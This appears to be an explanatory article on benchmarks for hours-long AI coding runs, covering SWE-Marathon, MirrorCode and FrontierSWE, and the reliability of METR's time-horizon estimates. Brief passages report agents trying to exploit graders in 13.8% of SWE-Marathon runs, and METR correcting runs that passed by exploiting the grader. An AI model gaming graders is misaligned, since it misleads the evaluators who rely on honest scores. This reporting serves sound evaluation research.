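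GPT-5 never declared the job finished in 84.5% of its runs, often because it paused for confirmation that it should continue, with no user there to reply. Qwen3's thinking model had the opposite problem and declared the job finished within 100 turns in 49% of its runs. The paper suggests that this model judged its code correct by reasoning about it instead of running it.

GPT-5's low score of 21.7% is therefore weak evidence of whether it could build a library. A harness that replied "continue" might have raised the score considerably. But persistence alone did not ensure a high score. Claude Sonnet 4 never stopped early by the paper's definition and left only 1.9% of its runs unfinished, yet it passed just 37% of the tests.

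Part of the remaining difficulty was making the files work together. Many libraries failed because one file couldn't import another, or because the agent had left out a file that Python needs to recognise a package. A library could fail to run even if its individual functions were correct. Some agents also made several edits without testing, and then had to fix several errors at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest score, usually ran tests soon after an edit.

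These results are for models from 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol's long unprompted runs on ProgramBench suggest that early stopping has become less of a problem, but they are weaker evidence that newer agents keep large programs consistent.

### A hundred requests for the same program

In ordinary software work, people keep asking for changes. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had agents build a small web server that stores and returns data, then gave them up to 100 further requests. Each request combined five changes, such as renaming a field or adding a type of record. A program generated the tests for every request, and the run ended when the agent failed them.

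Without feedback, even the best of the seven open-weight models, GLM-5 in the mini-swe-agent harness, passed an average of only 6.2 turns, including the original build. Many failures occurred because the agent ignored an explicit rule, such as which fields could be empty, even though it could still reread the rules in a file. Sobal and colleagues suspect that agents paid less attention to the rules as the conversation grew.

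Without feedback, GLM-5 passed 4.5 turns in the OpenCode harness. When it could see detailed test failures and try twice more on each request, it passed 57 turns. If every request is equally likely to fail, the failure rate fell from about 18% to 1.2%. The agent therefore repaired more than nine in ten failures, which is close to the repair rate in the 1,000-step example.

The agent needed detailed feedback. GLM-5 passed only 10.7 turns when Sobal and colleagues told it just that some tests had failed. The harness also mattered, since GLM-5 passed only 15.1 turns in mini-swe-agent even with detailed feedback. Some runs ended for reasons unrelated to the program, such as when agents accidentally shut down their own harness. The researchers left out closed models because of the cost, which they estimated at about $22,700 for one full set of runs with GPT-5.5.

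A program can pass all its tests and still become harder to change. Sobal and colleagues describe another benchmark, SlopCodeBench, that tracks this decline as agents extend their own solutions to 20 problems, typically over about five rounds. StaminaBench doesn't measure code quality, so a late failure there could come from tangled code, a forgotten rule or a harder request.

Agents can also break features that already work. On LongCLI-Bench, they broke at least one in 12% to 30% of runs. Feedback usually reduced this damage, but the share of Opus 4.6's runs that left every existing feature intact rose to 95% in the second round and then fell to 90% in the third. That drop is a single task, so it only weakly suggests that late repairs can cause new damage.

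### Choosing a remedy

An agent that starts with the wrong plan needs a different remedy from one that slowly damages a good program. More time helps the first agent only if it changes its approach. A person can review the plan, or the harness can make the agent explore the problem before writing code. If the agent has run the same failing command several times, the harness can require a new diagnosis or start a fresh agent.

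The second agent needs to protect the work it has already done. It should run all the tests after each change, including those for older features, and save every version that passes. If a later change breaks something, the agent can return to the last good version. Regularly cleaning up the code may also help, but rewriting working code can introduce new errors, so the agent should run the same tests after each cleanup.

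These two agents may both finish with 20% of the hidden tests passing, so a final score can't distinguish them. A tester can tell them apart by saving the program at regular intervals and running the hidden tests on every saved version. If the score never rose above 20%, the agent probably needed a better start. If it reached 80% and then fell, the agent had a much better program and needed a way to keep it.

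## What do agents score on benchmarks that take hours?

In results from June to October 2026, the best agents completed between a quarter and just over half of the tasks on the main benchmarks for long coding runs. The scores are hard to compare because the benchmarks define success differently. A program that passes 99% of its tests can score zero on one benchmark and nearly full marks on another.

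### SWE-Marathon

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 20 projects that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. In eight, the agent writes its own version of existing software, such as a C compiler. In another five it copies a web product, five involve machine learning, and two are optimisation problems. The time limit is between 2 and 10 hours, and agents aren't told what it is.

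One task is to build a copy of Slack, the workplace chat application. The agent has to write three servers that share their data, so people on different servers see the same messages in the same order. If one server crashes, the other two must keep working. The application also has to accept users of IRC, an older chat system.

The grader first runs 143 automated tests on the finished application. A second agent then opens it in a browser and tries to sign up, find a channel and post a message. A separate judge scores the evidence from that session against a list of criteria. The final score is the lower of the two stages' scores. In one attempt, the servers passed the automated checks, but users couldn't get past the registration window, so the attempt failed.

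Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of harness and model, with five attempts at each task. The 1,300 runs used an average of 27.2 million tokens each, with a median of 7.6 million and a maximum of 877 million. The models wrote about 0.5% of these tokens, and most of the rest was history that the harness resent at each step.

No combination of model and coding agent solved more than 30% of the tasks. The best result reported in a talk on the benchmark was 26%, by Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code (AI Engineer, 2026). Agents tried to exploit the grader in 13.8% of the runs, but none earned credit that way.

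Runs that used more tokens weren't more successful. When Desai and colleagues ranked the attempts at each task by token use, the lowest fifth passed 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%. In the Terminus 2 harness, none of the 71 scored runs that needed a summary of their history (compaction) passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. An agent that is stuck keeps using tokens until it fills its context window, so these results don't show that extra work or compaction causes failure. In the controlled KernelBench comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, compaction helped.

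### Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

SWE-Marathon's main score gives no credit for an unfinished project. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead divides each of its 46 tasks into subtasks and gives credit for each one. Many of the tasks involve programming, such as speeding up a database or building a vector-search service, but agents also work on legal cases and play chess. The time limit is 90 minutes.

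Each subtask $k$ has a score $r_k$ between 0 and 1 and a weight $w_k$. The score for the whole task is the weighted average:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a vector-search task has three subtasks. The service starts correctly (score 1, weight 1), its answers are mostly accurate (0.8, weight 1), and it reaches half the target speed (0.5, weight 2). Then $R$ is (1 + 0.8 + 1)/4, or 0.7.

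Li and colleagues count a task as solved if $R$ is at least 0.95. Grok 4.5 solved the most, 13 of the 46 tasks (28.3%), though it had a perfect score on only nine (19.6%). GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved seven each, and the 17 models solved 6.4% of the tasks on average.

The partial scores show much more progress than the pass rate does. Of 782 runs, 50 solved the task, 241 scored below 0.05, and the other 491 made some progress but failed. Kimi K2.6 solved no tasks but scored between 0.75 and 0.95 on five of them, including a 0.94. Ten of the models never solved a task, so pass-or-fail scoring would have tied them for last.

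Grok 4.5 also ranks first when partial credit is counted, with an average score of 0.51. The rankings with and without partial credit otherwise agree only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Li and colleagues argue that partial scores are necessary to rank models on tasks this difficult. Their argument is convincing for models whose scores are far apart, but each model attempted each task only once, so a smaller gap, such as that between GLM-5.2 (0.32) and GPT-5.4 (0.27), could be noise.

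The benchmark also partly tests speed, since the agent was still working when the 90 minutes ended in 79% of the unsolved runs. Few of these runs were almost finished, though. Their average score was between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. A limit of several hours might have changed the results a lot, but a few more minutes probably would not have.

Other agents stopped too soon. Li and colleagues found 14 runs in which the agent scored at least 0.75 but ended the run itself before solving the task. On one legal task, seven models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left.

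### FrontierSWE

The first version of FrontierSWE had 17 tasks, such as optimising compilers and training models to predict protein structure. According to Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*, agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task and solved almost none of them.

A pass rate can't rank models that all fail, so the original leaderboard used a score called dominance, which compares each model's results with the other models'. CodeSOTA lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 83%, GPT-5.5 at 79% and Qwen3.6-Plus, the lowest of 11 models, at 24%. A score of 83% means that Opus 4.8 did better than most of its competitors, possibly on tasks that none of them finished. It doesn't measure how much of the work Opus 4.8 completed.

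A score of this kind also depends on which models are compared. A model that beats six of its ten rivals wins 60% of its comparisons. Adding two weaker models raises its score to 67%, or eight of twelve, though its work hasn't changed. Comparative scoring may also help explain why GLM-5.2 nearly matched Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE but fell far behind it on SWE-Marathon.

The second version, from September 2026, dropped this system. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks in software development, performance, scientific computing, visual reasoning and AI research. In one, the agent rewrites git in the programming language Zig, and in another it decodes speech from recordings of brain activity. Each run can last 20 hours and gets a score from 0% to 100%. The leaderboard shows the average of five runs per task, along with the best and worst.

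All models now run in the same simple harness, so they may score higher in a better one, such as the loop Yan and colleagues built.

### MirrorCode

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, has the strictest definition of success. The agent must rebuild a program so that its version produces exactly the same output as the original on every test. It can run the original and read its documentation. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests, so an agent can't pass by storing the expected outputs.

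When Epoch AI released the benchmark in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every model failed on the most complex programs.

Opus 4.7's 14-hour rebuild of gotree is not strictly a success by this standard. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports in a note that the best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a rarely used command. Epoch AI reasonably calls this near-perfect, but it gets the same score as submitting nothing.

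The original programs are mostly open source, so the models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of it and failed on others that did, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain most of the results, though it may have helped. Three of the 25 programs are private, which gives future tests some protection against memorisation.

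Epoch AI's current leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages. It limits each attempt to 10 billion tokens and seven days, so it would cut off a run like the earlier 19-day one. Its scores aren't comparable with those in the original paper, which included the small programs and had no time limit.

### The scores side by side

| Benchmark | Tasks | Length of run | Requirement for success | Best score |
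|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Limit of 2 to 10 hours | Pass every required check | 26%, Claude Opus 4.8 (mid-2026) |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 46 | Limit of 90 minutes | Earn 95% of the credit for subtasks | 28.3%, Grok 4.5 (October 2026) |
| FrontierSWE, first version | 17 | 11 hours on average | None, since the score compares entrants | 83%, Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) |
| MirrorCode | 25 programs | No time limit at first, now 7 days | Match the original's output on every test | 56%, Claude Opus 4.7 (June 2026) |

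Newer models have overtaken several of the table's leading models on other benchmarks. Snorkel AI (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 62.1% of the tasks on Senior SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark that includes open-ended features, when judged by tests alone. This was 40% more than Opus 4.8 solved. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, a later model, scored 35.0% on five autonomous AI research tasks, compared with 32.1% for Opus 5. The best models of December 2026 would therefore probably score higher than those in the table.

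### What each grading method misses

Hidden tests work best when a program has one correct output, as on MirrorCode. They can't detect a confusing interface or tangled code unless someone has written a test for it. If an agent sees no tests, its instructions have to include details that an engineer would normally learn from feedback. Most SWE-Marathon tasks therefore give the agent visible tests and use stricter hidden ones for the final score.

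The hidden tests matter because agents can be wrong about their own results. One SWE-Marathon task was to extend an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers. Opus 4.7 ran 34,212 checks without a failure and submitted its work. The hidden tests included cases that its own checks had wrongly accepted, and the attempt failed.

Subtask checks show how far an agent got, but someone has to choose the subtasks and their weights. An agent that takes an unexpected route may earn less credit than its work deserves. Parts that pass separately may fail together, like the NL2Repo-Bench libraries whose files couldn't import one another. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench's grader runs only at the end, so it gives no credit for work the agent later broke.

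A fixed numeric target is easy to check, but a pass-or-fail score doesn't show how far a result beat or missed it. For example, one SWE-Marathon task requires a program that runs in fewer than 1,250 cycles on a simulated processor. A program that takes 1,250 cycles fails, while one that takes 900 gets no more credit than one that takes 1,249.

Another SWE-Marathon task avoids this by scoring the speed itself. The agent converts a robot-control model from one machine-learning library to another and makes it fast. The score is

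$$\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \exp\left(1 - \frac{t_{\text{new}}}{t_{\text{baseline}}}\right)$$

where the first factor is 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the two times are those of the agent's program and a reference version. A wrong program scores zero, however fast it runs. A correct one scores 1 at the reference speed, 1.65 at twice that speed and 2.46 at ten times that speed. The formula therefore gives the fivefold improvement from twice to ten times the speed less than half as much again.

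Most of GPT-5.5's attempts at this task were correct, and the best reduced the running time from 65.9 to 6.1 milliseconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts and Opus 4.7 never did, usually because its conversion was incomplete. Measuring speed alone would have missed the incomplete conversions. The combined score still doesn't measure whether another engineer could maintain the code.

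An agent that operates the finished application can find problems that automated tests miss, such as the registration window in the Slack copy. But it checks only the actions on its list and may not notice that the application loses messages after a crash. It can also grade too leniently, as Anthropic found with its own evaluator. SWE-Marathon uses the lower of the two stages' scores, so a good-looking interface can't make up for a broken server.

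Expert review covers qualities that are hard to test, such as whether a change fits the design of the project. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, maintainers of open-source projects wrote criteria for code they would accept. Each criterion has a weight, and a solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. The tasks are changes to existing programs and are larger than those in the previous version, but a larger change doesn't necessarily take an agent hours.

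Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, down from 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version of the benchmark. Grok 4.7 fell much further, from 47.6% to 28.6%. Cognition both enlarged the tasks and made the criteria stricter, so we can't tell from these scores which change lowered Grok's score more. The method also depends on the taste of the maintainers who wrote the criteria, and they can't anticipate every good or bad solution. Cognition sells its own coding agent, which is another reason to want similar results from someone else.

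Judging quality can reverse a ranking. In Ehrenberg (2026), *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, the "basic" rate counts solutions that behave correctly, while the "tasteful" rate adds requirements for design and code quality:

| Model | Basic | Tasteful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

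GPT-5.5 ranks first on one measure and last on the other. It might suit someone who wants a working prototype, but anyone who has to maintain the code for years has good reason to prefer Fable 5.

### Nearly finished, or not working at all

On SWE-Marathon's compiler task, Opus 4.7 stopped with 778 of the 780 visible tests passing, and the attempt scored zero. Giving no credit for a nearly correct compiler is defensible, because a compiler that silently mistranslates a program can do serious damage. But a researcher who saw only the zero would badly underestimate what the agent had built. If the previous model had passed only 300 tests, the researcher would also miss the progress, since both would score zero.

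Partial credit can instead overstate success. Desai and colleagues also calculate partial scores as a diagnostic, and for web products these give equal weight to the automated tests and the browser criteria. A chat application that let nobody sign up and met none of the browser criteria would still score 50% if it passed every automated test. An attempt that the grader rejects for cheating can also keep a high partial score, which is one reason Desai and colleagues warn against treating these scores as success.

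The share of tests that pass is also a poor measure of how much of the work is done. GLM-5.1 had to build a language server, the program that gives a code editor features such as finding a definition. It matched 42.8% of the expected responses in the main set of tests, although several features barely existed. Easy features may have more tests than hard ones, and the last few failures may take longer to fix than all the earlier ones.

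Strict and lenient scoring can produce very different results. On a benchmark of how code quality declines as a program grows, Snorkel AI lists GPT-5.6 Sol with a "core" solve rate of 70.9% and a "strict" solve rate of 14.3% for the same runs.

A leaderboard can publish both a pass rate and an average score. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 long professional tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon has a pass rate of 45.9% and an average score of 77.4%. Opus 5.5 passes slightly more tasks than GPT-6 Astra (43.4% against 42.6%), but GPT-6 Astra has the higher average score (73.1% against 71.6%). Both gaps are too small to be a strong reason to prefer either model.

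## How is the time horizon calculated, and why does it become unreliable beyond a day?

Scores of 26% on SWE-Marathon and 56% on MirrorCode don't show which model is better, because the two benchmarks have different tasks and rules. METR's 50% time horizon puts models on a common scale by expressing their ability in hours of human work. But the method needs tasks that the best models usually fail, and METR began to run out of them in early 2026.

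### From human times to a curve

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original 2025 paper, they earned bonuses for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

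A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{2 \times 8}$, or four hours, while the ordinary average is five. In their re-analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that people typically made about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate.

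METR then chooses a harness for the model using a small set of practice tasks, and runs it six times on each real task, up to a limit on tokens and time. Each run passes or fails. Software and people look for runs that passed by exploiting the grader, and reviewers correct the scores of those runs.

The last step is to fit a curve that links human time to success. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula that is equivalent to

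$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the predicted chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This logistic curve has the same S-shape as the *EdgeBench* formula, but it falls instead of rising.

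These are the predictions for two imaginary models that both have a 50% horizon of four hours:

| Human time | Steep curve ($\beta = 1$) | Shallow curve ($\beta = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 20% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%, or $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. It is one hour for the steep curve and 15 minutes for the shallow one, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes, which implies a shallow slope of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would complete 71% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks.

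An agent that succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length rarely has a 50% chance on each one. In METR's tests of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, around METR's estimate of its horizon at the time, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six runs at one task therefore provide much less information than single runs at six different tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

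To fit the curve, METR finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the recorded passes and failures most likely. Similar tasks form a family, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get the confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws random samples of families, tasks and runs from its data, fits the curve to each sample and records how much the horizon varies.

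The logistic curve is a convenient choice, not a theory of how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied the method to maths puzzles, also tried a curve in which success falls exponentially with human time, as in Ord's half-life model. Both curves ranked the models in much the same order. The choice of curve matters more when extrapolating beyond the lengths of the tasks tested.

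### When the hard tasks run out

Suppose that the longest tasks in a test take a person 16 hours, that there are 20 of them, and that a model solves 90% of the one-hour tasks. Drawing METR's curve through the success rates at one hour and 16 hours gives these horizons:

| 16-hour tasks solved | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 16 hours |
| 11 of 20 | 21 hours |
| 12 of 20 | 30 hours |
| 13 of 20 | 47 hours |
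| 14 of 20 | 91 hours |

The fourteenth success might be luck, yet it nearly doubles the horizon. For a weaker model, a sixth success would raise the horizon only from 6.3 to 7.4 hours, because its curve crosses 50% between the two measured points. With 18 successes, the curve is flat and never reaches 50%.

In January 2026, METR tried to address this problem with a larger suite called Time Horizon 1.1. It raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks, compared with six of the 14 in the old suite. The whole increase in long tasks therefore came from tasks with estimated times.

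The extra tasks did narrow the intervals. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 had been 4.4 times its estimated horizon and was now 2.3 times. They also moved the estimates themselves, as these 50% horizons in minutes show:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

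Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, progress looked faster. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 when measured since 2023, and from 109 to 89 when measured since 2024. METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new estimates mostly lay within the old intervals, so the results from the two suites are consistent, but changing the tasks can alter the apparent speed of progress.

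The time horizon also depends on the kinds of tasks in the suite. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR's old suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which models improved during 2025. Most of those between two and four hours were cybersecurity tasks, so training a model on hacking contests could raise its horizon without making it much better at other programming.

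### Claude Opus 4.6

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. This was twice its estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was two months older. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". The lower end would put Opus 4.6 roughly level with Opus 4.5.

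METR couldn't set a tighter upper limit on Opus 4.6's time horizon because the model could do too many of the hardest tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

The estimate also depends on small decisions in the analysis. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. As a result, strong models' curves crossed 50% at longer task lengths. METR calls the penalty a mistake, and removing its effect cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

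METR then tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same runs. These are the results for Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's method after the March correction | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| The same slope for all models | a little over 8 hours |
| Correction for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
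| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is the strangest, since the 50% horizon fell by three hours when METR no longer counted some of the model's failures. Those failures were on very short tasks, where the logistic curve predicts almost certain success. Even a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon. Without them, the curve was steeper, so the 50% horizon fell while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

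Using the same slope for every model avoids part of this problem, because a few odd failures can no longer change the slope of one model's curve. It also best predicted results on whole families of tasks that METR had left out, so eight hours is at least as defensible an estimate as 12.

The private-only result shows how much a few tasks can matter. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including five machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. On four of these problems, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR suspects the model is just very good at optimisation. If so, the successes are real, but they still account for most of a five-hour difference in a figure that many people read as a general measure of ability.

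All these results lie within the original interval. METR considers the choice of tasks a greater source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis, and the interval already accounts for that. Quoting the 12 hours without the interval omits the more informative part of the measurement.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* put its horizon at roughly 16 hours, the upper edge of METR's range. METR noted alongside the result that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. No task in the suite would take a person more than 30 hours, so METR had little data from very long tasks to show where the curve should fall.

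A horizon near the limit can also be too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* cites agents that wrote a browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though the results had flaws. The gotree rebuild is similar. These projects had unusually precise specifications, so they don't prove a horizon of several weeks, but they do show that a model with a 16-hour horizon can sometimes do longer tasks.

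### How long does a task really take?

Errors in the human times cause errors in the time horizons. METR compared people who had done the same task and estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. Where METR had both an estimate and measured times, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured times. A task estimated at 16 hours could therefore take four hours.

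Such errors don't cancel out among the longest tasks. These tasks rank as the longest partly because someone overestimated how long they take people, just as the fastest of 600 timings is fastest partly because of luck. A model that solves them gets credit for more human work than it did.

METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the human times, tracking how the horizon changed, and extending the trend back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the horizon by 25% to 40% with most of the curves it tried on the full suite. The method is rough, since adding about as much noise as the data already contain raised the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%. A simpler check, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

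Leaving out failed human attempts causes the opposite error. Suppose four people try a task, two finish in three hours, and two give up after eight. METR records three hours, though a typical professional would need longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. This could offset much of METR's noise correction, so it isn't clear that the published figures are too high overall.

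Critics also object to the choice of people. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin describes them as an exceedingly small and biased sample of the researchers' own peers. METR says that most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They may well work faster than the average programmer, which would make tasks look shorter and horizons lower.

But they had never seen the projects before. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and says its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need. Someone who has worked on the program for years might finish a two-hour task on METR's scale in half an hour. This matters to a company estimating how much of its own staff's time an agent could save.

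ErnestScribbler estimated that the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if METR's whole group were faster or slower than it should be by about as much as people differ from one another. A measured horizon of 12 hours could then really be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

The growth rate is much more reliable than the time horizon itself. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, a rise from 6 to 12 hours would really be a rise from 3 to 6, which is still one doubling. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. A bias that changes with task length, however, would distort the growth rate. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look too short relative to the short ones, and true growth would be faster than the plot suggests. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this and has asked METR for it.

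### Uneven steps in difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, a set of methods that examiners use to work out both the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In their simpler version, the chance of success depends on

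$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1 - p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$ and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's approach amounts to drawing $f$ as a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, as long as it never went down, and used the same bend for every model.

The line was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A half-hour task in METR's suite is therefore hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute one. This makes extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's plot.

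The curved version predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than the straight line on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the different versions give almost the same results. The re-analysis therefore changes the earlier part of the trend more than the recent part, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

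The re-analysis also plotted the abilities $\alpha_j$ without converting them into hours. After rescaling, these were almost identical to METR's published horizons ($R^2 = 0.996$), and matched them more closely than the re-analysis's own horizons did. METR's plot may therefore be a good measure of ability in software tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

Their most important warning is that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond the 30 hours that METR's suite covers. If 200-hour tasks are mostly a series of routine steps, and so hardly more difficult for an agent than 30-hour ones, a slightly better model could jump from a horizon of 30 hours to one of 200. If they instead require something agents are bad at, such as keeping a large program consistent, models could improve a great deal while their horizons barely changed. METR can't determine which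 is the case from a curve fitted to shorter tasks.

### Could the growth be levelling off?

METR draws the growth in time horizons as an exponential trend, which never slows. Some technologies instead follow an S-curve that starts out exponential and then levels off. The two look alike for a long time. Imagine a horizon that starts at one hour and initially doubles about every four months, with no ceiling, a ceiling of 1,000 hours or a ceiling of 100 hours:

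| Time since the start | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 hours | 7.9 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 2 years | 64 hours | 60 hours | 39 hours |
| 3 years | 512 hours | 339 hours | 84 hours |

METR's estimates can often be off by a factor of two in either direction, so two years of data wouldn't reliably separate these curves. Jonas Moss, whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued in February 2026 that METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories.

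METR rejects the S-curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It adds that when the data cover only the left side of such a curve, tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust any estimate of the ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling. METR also found that the exponential trend fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a certain date. That comparison covered only models released up to March 2025.

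A time-horizon ceiling of around five hours, close to where Opus 4.5 stood at the end of 2025, is hard to reconcile with later results from Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 doesn't rule it out alone, because the lower end of the interval is five hours. But the 14 long tasks that Opus 4.6 solved and the week-long programs that agents have since rebuilt make it very unlikely. A ceiling of several hundred hours would be compatible with all of this evidence.

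### Tidy tasks

Witkin mainly objects that METR's tasks are unlike real work. The original paper lists several differences. A program can score every task, and the tasks involve no other agents to work or compete with. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic scoring tends to select clear-cut tasks.

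METR accepts much of this. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. It says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, or even do eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

Witkin goes further and argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That is a fair criticism of people who use the plot to forecast employment, but the benchmark does measure something real. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty well across METR's software tasks as a whole. The relationship is much weaker elsewhere. They cite METR's own work on video understanding and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues on a wide range of workplace tasks, both of which found a low correlation between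 human time and AI success.

A time horizon measured in one field is a poor guide to another, and may not even apply to real work in the same field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour internal research tasks, months after METR had put a public model's horizon at about 16 hours.

### The November 2026 update

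METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of its original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, and that METR had to build much longer ones. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* expressed doubt that new tasks could keep up with the models.

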